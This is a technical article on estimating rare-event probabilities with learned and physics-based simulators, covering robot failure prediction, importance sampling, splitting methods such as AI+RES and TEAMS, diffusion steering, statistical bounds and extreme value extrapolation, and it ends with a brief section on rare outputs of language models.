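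Xu and colleagues tested CureWM on LIBERO, which has four suites of simulated robot-arm tasks. The altered training sequences came only from the Goal suite. In each cell, the first number is for a model given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary data, and the second is for CureWM.

| Suite | Optimism | Discrimination | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
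| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On the Goal suite, the repaired model overpredicted success much less and distinguished failures from successes better, but it produced somewhat more false alarms. The repair partly carried over to two of the other three suites, which test it on other tasks.

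On LIBERO-10, the model gave low values to nearly every sequence, and its ranking was no better than guessing. It predicted failure for 99.4% of the sequences that succeeded, so its optimism rate of 2.5%, the best in the table, does not show that it could tell failures from successes.

The Goal result in the table is also the best of four training runs, in which optimism ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. The test used the same types of alteration as the training, so it favours CureWM over methods trained on other kinds of failure. This affects one of the paper's main comparisons, in which 140 altered failures improved the model much more than 140 ordinary policy failures. Xu and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

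A test on ordinary rollouts gives some independent support. On drawer and door tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa, the best repaired model separated 111 successes from 114 failures with a discrimination of 0.84, up from 0.63 before the repair. But the same network also controls the robot, and it became slightly worse at the tasks, opening a drawer in 25 of 30 attempts instead of 28.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down. Here the simulator generates video, and Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as optimistic if its last image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two rounds of tests, the number of optimistic predictions fell from 27 to 10 out of 30 failing sequences, and discrimination rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Three people also judged the videos from the first round, without knowing which model had made each one.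 They saw a success in 8 of 15 predictions before the repair and in none after it, so the automatic measure seems to have overcounted optimistic predictions for both models.

### Common failures and one-in-a-million failures

An improvement of this size is still far from enough to measure a low failure rate. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time, and we count failures with a model that makes the same errors as the repaired model on the Goal suite. We would count about 70% of the failures and 38% of the successes as failures, so the measured failure rate would be 38.3%. If the policy failed twice as often, the measured rate would be 38.6%. We could try to subtract the false alarms, but their rate is estimated from 1,196 sequences and is uncertain by at least 1.4 points, which is more than the 0.3-point difference we would need to detect.

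Most of these tests were designed to make failures common. Zhang and colleagues chose conditions in which the success rate drops by 30 points or more, and Xu and colleagues altered actions until many failed. Even the 5,000 reference episodes that Zhang and colleagues ran in RoboTwin would have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million episodes.

Why such a failure is rare determines what we can learn about it from the tests. Suppose a policy grips too weakly once in 100,000 attempts, and a weak grip drops the object one time in ten. The policy then drops the object this way once in a million attempts, but a few hundred deliberately weak grips are enough to check whether the simulator gets the one-in-ten rate right. The rate of weak grips depends on the states that the policy meets, and altered demonstrations don't reveal that rate.

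If the failure instead follows an ordinary action, because a gripper cable snaps or a foot lands on a loose stone, changing the actions won't produce it. A simulator could pass every test described here and still leave out such failures.

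## Estimating a rare probability with fewer rollouts

Even if a simulator can produce a one-in-a-million failure, ordinary rollouts will almost never include it. To estimate its probability, we need either very many rollouts or a way to push them toward the failure and correct the estimate for that push.

### Plain sampling

The simplest estimate comes from running n independent rollouts, counting those that contain the event, and dividing by n. If the true probability in the simulator is p, this estimate has a relative standard error of

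√((1 − p)/(np)).

For a rare event, this is close to the earlier 1/√N rule, where N = np is the expected number of events. At p = 0.00001, reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 10 million rollouts. If each covers two seconds of a robot's walk, that is about 230 days of simulated walking. A fast learned simulator can produce that much, which is a large part of its appeal, but a detailed climate model can't produce 10 million summers.

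The formula assumes independent rollouts. If the 10 million rollouts start from only 100 recorded states, and the risk depends strongly on the starting state, the choice of those 100 states will limit the accuracy.

More rollouts also don't reduce the simulator's own bias. In the running example, the model that learned a factor of 0.98 gives a chance of about 3% for at least one large event in 10,000 steps, while the true chance is 61%. A million rollouts would determine the model's figure to within 0.6% of its value but wouldn't bring it closer to the true one. If a simulator could be wrong by a factor of two, reducing the sampling error much below 10% has little benefit.

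All the methods below reduce sampling error for a given amount of computing. Whether they also avoid the learned model's bias depends on which model produces the runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and gives each outcome a weight that corrects for this. Let f be the density of outcomes in the simulator, q the density we draw from, and E the event. Then

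p = ∫ 1{x ∈ E} f(x) dx = ∫ 1{x ∈ E} [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

We draw x₁, …, xₙ from q, give each a weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x), add up the weights of the draws in E, and divide by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every outcome in E that f can.

Take the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is 0.0000317, or about one in 31,600. Instead of drawing around 0, we draw from a normal distribution centred on 4, so about half the draws exceed 4. The weight of a draw x is

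w(x) = exp(8 − 4x),

which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. With 1,000 draws, the relative error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million draws to do as well.

Shifting the draws too far can make the estimate worse. If we centred them on 8, nearly all would exceed 4, but most would lie far beyond it and have tiny weights. The estimate would depend on the few draws between 4 and 5, and with 1,000 draws its relative error would be over 300%.

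### Why the weights fail over long runs

A rollout has random noise at every step, so its weight is a product with one factor per step. In the running example, adding 0.2 to every shock moves the long-run average of x from 0 to 20, close to the threshold of 21.3. If z(t) is the shifted shock at step t, the weight of the whole rollout is the product of the factors

exp(0.02 − 0.2 z(t)).

The table shows how many rollouts from x = 0 we would need to estimate, to within 10%, the chance that x is above the threshold at one particular step.

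| How we draw the shocks | Event at step 100 | Event at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 158,000 | 74,000 |
| Add 0.2 to every shock | 1,700 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Match the shift to each shock's effect | 360 | 340 |

The constant shift saves a lot of computation at 100 steps but is unusable at 1,000. The shifts in the first 500 steps have almost no effect on x at step 1,000, but their factors still multiply the weight. A few rollouts then have enormous weights and the rest contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which statisticians call *weight degeneracy*.

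The last row avoids this by adding less to earlier shocks, because a shock's effect on x shrinks by 1% per step. For the event at step 1,000, we add 0.42 to the last shock, 0.42 × 0.99 to the one before, and so on. This works very well, but we could only work out these shifts because we know the system's equation and the exact time of the event. Nobody knows the equivalent shifts for a weather model with millions of variables.

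### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* makes copies of the runs that get closer to the event, without changing the noise distribution. Suppose the event has a one-in-a-million probability and we define six levels, the last of which is the event itself. At each stage, a run has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next level. We start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. We stop the others, make ten copies of each of the 100, and give each copy a tenth of the original run's weight. The copies continue with fresh noise, and about 100 reach the second level. After six stages, we estimate the event's probability by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached the next level at each stage.

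Each fraction has a relative error of about 9.5%, so the relative error of the product is about 9.5% × √6, or 23%. The calculation takes 6,000 partial runs, while plain sampling would need about 18 million full runs for the same error.

These figures are for an ideal case, in which all runs at a level have the same chance of going further and the copies evolve independently. In practice, some runs at a level are much more promising than others, and copies of one run stay similar for a while. Splitting therefore needs a good *ranking function*, which gives each run a number for how promising it looks. (The literature calls it a score function, but it is unrelated to the forecast scores described earlier.) In the running example, x itself is an ideal ranking function, since nothing else about the past affects the future.

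Splitting needs intermediate stages, so it suits events that build up. It can't help with a jump that happens without warning from an ordinary state, because no run looks more promising than any other until the jump happens. Importance sampling works well for these jumps if we can find the jump in the simulator's code. If the jump has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, we could raise that to 1 in 100 and multiply the run's weight by 0.01 each time the jump happens.

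### AI+RES: a learned emulator ranks the runs of a physics model

For a heatwave, today's temperature is a poor ranking function, because the weather pattern that will cause the heat may not have warmed the region yet. A forecast would be better, and a learned emulator can produce one with little compute. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses an emulator's forecasts for the ranking, in a method called AI+RES (AI plus rare event sampling).

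As in the long-run tests described earlier, the physics model was PlaSim and the emulator was a Pangu-based network trained on 100 years of PlaSim output. The target was the average temperature in the week from 1 August, over a block of nine grid cells in either France or the US Midwest. The method works as follows:

1. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from the same state, with tiny differences.
2. Pause all the runs every five days. At the first three pauses, do nothing, so that the runs have time to separate.
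3. At the last three pauses, which fall ten, five and zero days before the target week, run the emulator 100 times from each PlaSim state to the end of that week. The average predicted temperature is the run's ranking value.
4. Copy the runs with high values and stop some of those with low values, keeping the total at 400.
5. Perturb the surface pressure slightly, because PlaSim is deterministic and identical copies would otherwise stay identical. Then continue all the runs in PlaSim.
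6. At the end, add up the weights of the runs whose target week was hotter than the threshold.

The copying rule in step 4 is random. Let θ be a run's ranking value, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the 400 runs. At the first active pause, the expected number of copies is proportional to exp(1.6 θ). If the values follow a normal distribution, a run two standard deviations above the mean gets about 6.8 copies on average, and each copy counts as 1/6.8 of a run in the final sum. A run at the mean gets 0.28 copies on average, so it usually stops. The 1.6 in the exponent rises to 1.8 and then 2.0 at the later pauses, when the forecasts are more reliable. The rule also divides out the advantage a run received at the previous pause, so that the run doesn't get extra copies twice for the same promise.

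The expected number of copies times the weight of each copy is 1 whatever the emulator predicts, so the emulator's errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Because PlaSim produces all the weather in the final count, the method estimates the event's probability in PlaSim.

Rescaling θ removes any constant offset and any uniform shrinkage in the emulator's forecasts. We would expect some shrinkage toward typical temperatures, because this emulator was trained on absolute error. If every forecast anomaly were half as large as it should be, AI+RES would still make exactly the same copies. The emulator has to get the order and relative spacing of the runs right, which is much easier than getting the frequency of extreme heat right.

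The ranking function could instead be the probability that the run will exceed the threshold, which is the best choice in theory for a single threshold. Lancelin and colleagues used the average because they wanted to estimate the whole tail. The average also has a practical advantage for very rare events, because the number of forecasts exceeding the threshold, out of 100 emulator forecasts, would be zero for almost every run and so couldn't be used to rank them.

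### 400 runs against 50,000

To test AI+RES, Lancelin and colleagues also ran PlaSim 50,000 times from the same starting state. They repeated AI+RES ten times with 400 runs each, and its return periods agreed with this reference up to 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 plain runs were accurate only up to return periods of about 50 years, and fitting an extreme-value distribution to those runs gave much wider uncertainty ranges than AI+RES.

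The agreement is less well established for the rarest events, because 50,000 runs contain only about one event with a return period of 50,000 years. For a return period of 5,000 years, the reference has about ten events, so its own error is around 30%.

Lancelin and colleagues measured the saving both by how many extreme events each method produces for the same number of PlaSim runs and by the variance of the estimated probabilities. In the Midwest, the saving was more than a factor of 100 by both measures for a return period of 10,000 years. In France, the saving in variance peaked at a factor of about 25 for return periods near 2,500 years and fell to about 10 for the rarest events, a drop they attribute mostly to sampling error. All these factors are rough, because a variance estimated from ten repeats is uncertain by almost half.

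The emulator's ten-day forecasts of the most extreme cases were also notably less skilful in France, probably because soil moisture matters more there and the emulator doesn't receive it as an input. When Lancelin and colleagues replaced the emulator's forecasts with forecasts from PlaSim itself, the estimates became more precise, which shows that the emulator's errors had reduced their precision. Making the same replacement with a detailed climate model would take far too much computation.

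The speed-ups count only PlaSim's computing time and leave out the emulator's, which was substantial in this test. Each of the three active pauses needs 40,000 emulator forecasts. Together these forecasts cover about 1.4 million simulated days, compared with about 15,000 days of PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues report that their emulator ran only about ten times faster than PlaSim, so by this rough count, ranking the runs took about ten times as long as simulating them. That would cancel most of a hundredfold saving. However, PlaSim needs unusually little computing time, which is why they could check the method at all. With a much slower climate model and an emulator thousands of times faster than that model, ranking would add little to the total computing time.

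The return periods in this test also depend on the starting state. Every run began from the same state on 2 July, so a 1,000-year event is one that would occur in one summer out of 1,000 if every summer began in that state. For France, Lancelin and colleagues chose the state from the summer with the hottest target week in the emulator's 100 training years. To estimate the ordinary yearly risk, they suggest starting the runs in spring, early enough for the starting state's influence to fade by summer.

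### Unbiased, but often too low

An unbiased method gives the right answer on average over many repeats. Most of its estimates can still be far too low if the average depends on rare repeats that give very high values.

For example, if the copying rule uses a constant of 2.0, a run ranked two standard deviations below the mean gets about 0.0025 copies on average. If that run would have become a record heatwave, it survives in only about one of every 400 repeats, where it counts as 400 runs. In the other 399, the method stops the run and the estimate omits the heatwave.

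Lancelin and colleagues saw something like this when they ranked the runs by current temperature, the standard choice in earlier climate studies. The resulting curve flattened beyond return periods of about 100 years, as if heatwaves had an upper limit. This version has the same mathematical guarantee, but the ranking missed the paths that led to the hottest weeks. A learned emulator that misses some cause of extremes could produce the same false limit.

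To check for this problem, the analyst should repeat the whole algorithm from fresh runs, because copies within one repeat aren't independent. Another check is to trace the ancestry of the final runs. If 50 of the final 400 are extreme but descend from only two runs in early July, they carry much less information than 50 separate heatwaves. Lancelin and colleagues found that the diversity of ancestors stayed fairly high up to return periods of about 1,000 years. For rarer events, it fell quickly in the Midwest but stayed high in France.

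The analyst should combine repeats by averaging the estimated *probabilities*, because the guarantee applies to that average. The median can be too low. It also helps to compare the results with plain sampling at levels common enough for both methods, and to try a second ranking function. If a curve flattens with one ranking function but keeps rising with another, the flattening comes from the method.

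### The same emulator on its own

Counting heatwaves in the emulator alone, without running PlaSim, gave the wrong return periods when Lancelin and colleagues tried it as a baseline, even for events that should happen about once in ten years. Their 50,000 emulator runs, all from the same starting state, also got both the average and the variability of the target temperature wrong.

In France, the emulator's curve crossed PlaSim's near 2,000 years, so the emulator must have made heatwaves too frequent on one side of that return period and too rare on the other. A check at only that return period would have missed both errors. Lancelin and colleagues don't state on which side heatwaves were too rare. The Pangu-based emulator produced too few extremes in the free runs of Wikner and colleagues, which would fit with heatwaves being too rare beyond the crossing, but the two experiments differ too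 much to settle the question.

Both estimates relied on the same learned model. It gave the wrong heatwave frequencies when it simulated 50,000 runs itself, but using it as a ranking function helped produce the right frequencies from 400 physics-based runs. A simulator that fails the frequency checks described earlier may therefore still be useful for finding rare events, provided that a trusted model can simulate them.

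### Events that end before the copies separate

Splitting works poorly when an event is short. If we copy a run just as a rainstorm begins to exceed the threshold, the copies will still be almost identical when the storm ends a day later, so we get many copies of the same moderate storm and no severe ones.

Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, deal with this by going back in time before making a copy. Their method, TEAMS ("trying-early adaptive multilevel splitting"), starts with 16 or 32 runs of 35 days each and records the peak of each run, such as its heaviest daily rainfall. It then repeats the following steps:

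1. Raise the level, and retire the runs whose peaks fall below it.
2. Pick a surviving run and find when it first crossed the level.
3. Go back a fixed number of days before that crossing, change the random noise, and run the model forward again.
4. If the new run's peak is above the level, keep it. Otherwise, discard it and try another survivor.

The method weights the runs so that replacing some of them doesn't change the total weight. If it retires and replaces four of 16 runs, the four retired runs keep their weight of 1 and the 16 active runs each have a weight of 12/16, so the total is still 16.

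The most important choice is how far back to go, which Finkel and O'Gorman call the *advance split time*. If it is too short, the new run repeats its parent's storm, but if it is too long, the new run no longer resembles its parent, usually produces ordinary weather, and gets discarded. They tested values from 0 to 20 days and suggest estimating a good one from how quickly slightly different runs of the model diverge.

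TEAMS was tested on an idealised physics-based model of a planet covered entirely by ocean, targeting daily rainfall and temperature in a single grid cell. The model's climate is the same at every longitude, so pooling data from 30 longitudes gave a reference equivalent to more than 8,000 years of simulation. For long return periods, TEAMS needed about a fifth to a tenth as much simulation as plain sampling. For example, it could estimate a 150-year event from 20 years of simulation.

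The saving is much smaller than the best achieved with AI+RES, but TEAMS doesn't require training an emulator. The two methods were also tested on different events, and those used for AI+RES were much rarer, so the tests don't show which method is better.

TEAMS estimates the probability in the model that produces the runs. Finkel and O'Gorman used a physics-based model and added random disturbances to its rates of heating, moistening and wind change so that copies of a run would separate. These disturbances changed the model's climate somewhat, making heavy rain more extreme and lowering average temperatures, so the estimates describe the disturbed model, not the original. Finkel and O'Gorman note that the same algorithm could run on a fast learned model. It would then estimate the learned model's probability, with whatever bias that model has.

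### Steering a diffusion model toward a rare event

The methods so far treat the simulator as a black box that can be stopped, copied and restarted. But a diffusion model builds each sample in many small denoising steps, and we can push the sample toward the event at each one. The guidance described earlier does this, but it distorts the probabilities. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) introduces DireSMC, a method that adds weights to undo the distortion.

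The user first defines a *reward*, a smooth function that is higher for samples closer to the event. The event itself is a poor reward, because a yes-or-no outcome doesn't indicate which direction to push. At each denoising step, the method shifts each sample in the direction that raises the reward fastest, adds the usual noise, and updates the sample's weight. If v is the size of this shift divided by the noise's standard deviation, and ε is the standard normal noise in the direction of the shift, the shift multiplies the weight by

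exp(−vε − v²/2).

This is the same correction as in the shifted normal example, where the draws were centred on 4 instead of 0. Another factor accounts for the change in reward between steps, and the method removes the final reward from the weight when it adds up the samples in the event.

The weights could degenerate over many denoising steps, just as they do over a long rollout. To limit this, the method tracks the *effective sample size*,

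(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. If it falls too low, the method copies samples with high weights, drops those with low weights, and gives the survivors equal weights. It then moves the copies slightly at random so that they don't stay identical. Statisticians call this combination of weighting and copying *sequential Monte Carlo*. It is closely related to splitting, except that here the stages are denoising steps instead of moments in the simulated weather.

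Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any reward. As with AI+RES, a poorly chosen reward increases the variance, and the estimate can then be too low in most runs. They tested the method on a mixture of normal distributions with a known answer and on a diffusion-based climate emulator. For the emulator, the event was weather both hot and dry over the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. At probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the method was between 9 and 1,413 times more efficient than plain sampling.

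But DireSMC estimates the probability that the *diffusion model* gives to the event. The proof connects this to the distribution of the data only if the network has learned its denoising task exactly and the denoising steps become ever finer. A real network has learned the tail from few examples, or none. If it makes hot, dry weather ten times too rare, DireSMC will still be efficient, but its estimate will be about ten times too low.

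The method also defines the event on a single generated sample, so it applies directly to a model that generates a map, or a whole trajectory, at once. It is harder to apply to a simulator that runs diffusion separately for each time step, because the push at an early step would have to account for an event many steps later. AI+RES handles this with forecasts.

### Whose probability the estimate describes

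| Method | What produces the runs | Whose probability it estimates | Reported saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+RES | PlaSim, ranked by a learned emulator | PlaSim's | Roughly 10 to over 100 times for the rarest events |
| Emulator alone | The learned emulator | The emulator's | None (plain sampling) |
| TEAMS | An idealised physics-based climate model | That model's | 5 to 10 times |
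| DireSMC | A diffusion model | The diffusion model's | 9 to 1,413 times |

In principle, importance sampling can estimate the reference system's probability from rollouts of the learned simulator, which takes less compute to run. The rollouts are weighted with the reference as f and the learned simulator as q. Computing the weights requires the probability of every simulated step under both systems, and these probabilities aren't available when the reference is a deterministic physics model or a real robot.

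Even when we know both the model's and the true step distributions, reweighting can fail. Suppose we run the model with a factor of 0.98 from x = 0 and reweight its rollouts to match the true factor of 0.99. The correction at each step is tiny near zero but larger farther away, and beyond about 110 steps the variance of the weights is infinite, so adding more rollouts would never give a reliable error bar.

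It is safer to use the learned simulator only to choose which runs to pursue and to run them in the reference simulator, as AI+RES does. This could work for a walking robot if a trusted physics simulator can save and restore the complete state, including any memory the policy has. For example, the analyst could pause a few hundred physics runs every half second and use the learned simulator to predict what each will do next under the same policy.

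A count of imagined falls would be a poor ranking function. Singh's rebuilt simulators predicted at most 12% of falls that were only 0.2 seconds away, so the count would be zero for almost every run. The lowest predicted body height or the largest predicted tilt might still separate a stumbling robot from a steady one. If the chosen measure didn't, repeated estimates would vary widely or miss most falls, and the analyst could instead rank runs by the tilt measured in the physics simulator.

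None of this can be done on a real robot, because nobody can return it to the exact middle of a stumble and let it continue 20 times. The resulting fall rate is therefore the rate in the physics simulator, and any contact or surface the simulator models badly will affect the estimate.

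## Bounding the answer when no trusted simulator exists

AI+RES and importance sampling both need a reference model that the analyst trusts and can run. No such model exists for many robots or for the real climate. In those cases, the analyst has a learned simulator of unknown accuracy and a limited number of observations of the real system. Those observations can still put an upper bound on the event's probability.

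### What a clean record shows

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and n independent trials pass without it. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Running 3,000 trials without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 0.001. If a learned simulator estimates the rate at 0.00001 and is right, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is 97%. The chance is still 74% if the true rate is ten times higher, 22% if it is fifty times higher, and 5% if it is a hundred times higher. The clean record is therefore compatible with a correct simulator and with one that understates the risk almost a hundredfold. Lowering the bound to 0.00001 would take 300,000 clean trials, or about 14 months of continuous testing at two minutes each.

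The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and to about 6.3/n with two. The same argument gives a lower bound of T/3 years on the return period of an event that has not occurred in T years of observations. If a certain heatwave has not occurred in forty years, we can conclude only that its return period is probably longer than 13 years.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of later use. Suppose a team runs its 3,000 trials over 30 days, and the floor's slipperiness changes from day to day but not within a day. If the robot falls only on very slippery floors, the team has tested only 30 floor conditions, and the bound on the share of dangerous days is about 10%. Trials of an old version of the policy don't count toward the bound for a new version unless the team can show that the change doesn't affect the failure being bounded.

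When a failure has a known precursor, it can help to bound the probability of the precursor and the probability of failure after it separately. In the earlier weak-grip example, suppose 3,000 ordinary attempts contain no weak grips, and the robot drops the object in 30 of 300 attempts with a deliberately weak grip. If we split the 5% error equally, allowing 2.5% for each bound, the bounds are 0.0012 for a weak grip and 0.14 for a drop after one. Their product is 0.00017, about six times tighter than the bound from counting drops, but it covers only drops that follow a weak grip.

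### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures ignores how close the other trials came. Extreme value extrapolation uses that information. The analyst records a continuous quantity X, such as daily rainfall or a robot's largest tilt in each trial, chooses a high threshold u, and fits a curve to the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

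P(X > x | X > u) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the *shape parameter*, sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at u + σ/|ξ|.

Small changes in ξ have a large effect far beyond the data. In the table, X exceeds u once a year on average, and only ξ varies.

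| Shape ξ | Height of the 10,000-year event above u | Return period of an event 9.2σ above u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.2σ | impossible |
| −0.1 | 6.0σ | about 100 billion years |
| 0 | 9.2σ | 10,000 years |
| 0.1 | 15.1σ | about 700 years |
| 0.2 | 26.5σ | about 180 years |

With n independent values above the threshold, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. If 40 values give an estimate of zero, the standard error is about 0.16, and the 95% interval includes every value of ξ in the table.

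The choice of threshold adds another error. A low threshold keeps more data, but ordinary values then influence the fit. Paciorek and Cooley could measure this effect because their emulator had produced 10,560 years of weather. They fitted the rainfall in each grid cell with ten thresholds, which kept between 3,857 and 39 of the wettest days. As the threshold rose, the estimates of ξ fell, and so did the estimated 100,000-year rainfall, which largely settled once 499 days or fewer remained. They could also compare the fits with the simulated rainfall at return periods of 1,000 and 10,000 years. Fits to 499 days or fewer agreed closely, fits to more days gave somewhat too much rainfall, and the common method of fitting yearly maxima gave far too much in the wettest places. The threshold hardly mattered for temperature.

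Real rainfall records are too short for such a high threshold. Keeping 499 days from 10,560 years is about one day every 21 years, which would leave four days from an 83-year record. An analyst with only that record has to use a lower threshold and accept a possible bias. In the emulator's rainfall, the bias was upward.

The fit also assumes that the values are independent, that conditions don't change, and that the unseen extremes follow the same tail. Analysts can handle dependence by keeping one value per cluster. The last assumption is harder to check. In the version of the running example with rare jumps of 30, if the record contains no jump, the slow build-ups produce a smooth tail, and a curve fitted to it misses the jumps. A robot's tilt may also behave differently beyond the angle at which the robot can no longer recover. If all the data come from tilts below 25 degrees, analysts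 can't learn from the fitted curve that a tilt of 35 degrees nearly always ends in a fall.

A learned simulator can supply plenty of data for fitting the curve, but the fit describes the simulator's tail, which may differ from the real system's. In the running example, a fit to a very long run of the model with a factor of 0.98 would have a tiny standard error and still make large events 115 times too rare. Any error in the emulator's tail likewise carries over to the rainfall fits above.

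### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A few real trials can also measure the simulator's error directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim, which runs the same policy on matching real and simulated setups. Let Y be the real score in a setup and f the simulated score. With n pairs and N further simulations, the simplest version of the estimate is

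(average of f over the N simulations) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of the further simulations and, within the pairs, in 78% of simulated trials and 70% of real ones. The correction is 70 − 78 = −8 points, so the estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the further simulations draw their setups from the same distribution.

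The variance is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

More simulations shrink the second term but not the first, so the pairs limit the accuracy. The method beats real trials alone only if Y − f has lower variance than Y. If Y and f have equal variances, this requires their correlation to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that moved toy kitchen objects, using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials. For one policy, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they restricted that policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator did not help. The savings depend on the same-distribution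 condition, which held only roughly because the additional simulations used objects from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones.

The scores in these tests were average degrees of success, and the method does much worse with rare failures. Its estimates are right on average over many repeats, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001 and the simulator gives 0.00001. There is a 94% chance that 60 pairs will contain no real failure. If they contain no simulated failure either, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.00001, a hundred times too low. If one pair contains a real failure that the simulator missed, the correction is 1/60 and the estimate jumps to 1.7%, about 17 times too high.

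A confidence bound reflects the uncertainty better, but using the simulator barely tightens it. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the probability that the robot fails in reality while succeeding in simulation. If n pairs of real and simulated trials contain no such case, that probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 pairs and a simulated failure rate of 0.00001, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.001, almost the same as the bound from 3,000 real trials without a failure.

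Pairs would be more informative if they came close to failure. The analyst could use the simulator to find risky setups, run more of the real trials there, and weight the results to correct for that choice. For future work, Badithela and colleagues similarly suggest running more real trials where the simulator disagrees most with reality. The analyst could also pair a continuous measure, such as the robot's largest tilt. This can show that the simulator makes large tilts too rare, but going from large tilts to falls still requires an extrapolation or a test.

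### Improving the simulator's tail

If real failures are too scarce for a correction, one might try to make the simulator's own tail more reliable. Zhao and colleagues pool samples from versions of a generative model saved during one training run, as described earlier. They divide the squared error of a tail estimate into three parts, which are roughly

(shared bias)² + (variance between versions)/K + sampling error,

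where K is the number of effectively independent versions. Pooling reduces only the middle part. For their diffusion model, K was 95% of the number of versions pooled. For a GAN designed for tail risk, it was only 15%, because versions saved close together made similar errors, and pooling hardly helped.

They tested the method on the worst 5% of outcomes of 65 trading strategies, estimating both the loss at the edge of that tail and the average loss within it. With 1,000 samples in total, pooling 20 versions of the diffusion model cut its average relative error on market data from about 22% to 11%. But using the historical outcomes directly, with no generative model, also gave an error of about 11%. On synthetic data, the historical method had a slightly lower error, 3.4% against 3.7% for pooling. Pooling therefore removed most of the error added by choosing a single version, but didn't clearly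 improve on the historical data. A 5% tail is also far from rare, since it contains 50 of every 1,000 samples. The results don't show whether pooling would help with an event missing from the historical data.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, address the bias itself. They want a simulator in which no policy has a very different *value*, or expected total reward, from its value in the real system. Formally, they choose the model that minimises

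max over policies π of |V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)|.

If the reward is 1 for a fall that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of a fall, apart from discounting. A small maximum would therefore mean the simulator's fall rate is nearly right for every policy.

Searching all policies is impractical, so the algorithm uses a second network, the *critic*, to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. It repeatedly trains the critic on the current data, updates the simulator to reduce the differences the critic detects, and collects new real data where those differences are largest. In the larger experiments, a policy collects this data and receives the critic's estimate of the simulator's error as its reward.

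Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap in value is at most the average one-step error multiplied by κ and a constant, with an allowance for the critic's imperfections. The number κ measures coverage. No policy under consideration may visit a state and action more than κ times as often as they appear in the data. If some policy reaches a state that the data never include, no finite κ exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose for rare events. With κ = 100 and a constant of 1, guaranteeing a fall probability to within 0.00001 would require an average one-step error below 0.0000001.

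In five simulated control tasks, the method's errors in sensitive regions, such as around ground contact, were 1.55 to 2.20 times lower than those of ordinary training. In one task, its average error over all states got worse. The comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary model had only the initial data, which under-represented those regions. In a fairer second experiment, both methods could take a million steps in the reference system, and Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the critic's simulator came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary simulator failed in three.

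However, the "real environment" in that experiment was MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where reaching dangerous states does no damage. On a physical robot, seeking out the learned simulator's worst errors might cause many hard falls. The experiments measured prediction errors and rewards, so we don't know how much the method improves an estimated fall rate.

### The same problem in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers can test it on thousands or millions of inputs, but users may later send billions. The developers are testing the real system, so there is no error from a learned simulator, but they still have to extrapolate from a small sample to a much larger one.

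Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often a small language model's most likely next token is a given rare one, when the inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its logits (the scores from which it computes each token's probability), and calculates how often the rare token's score would be highest. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling.

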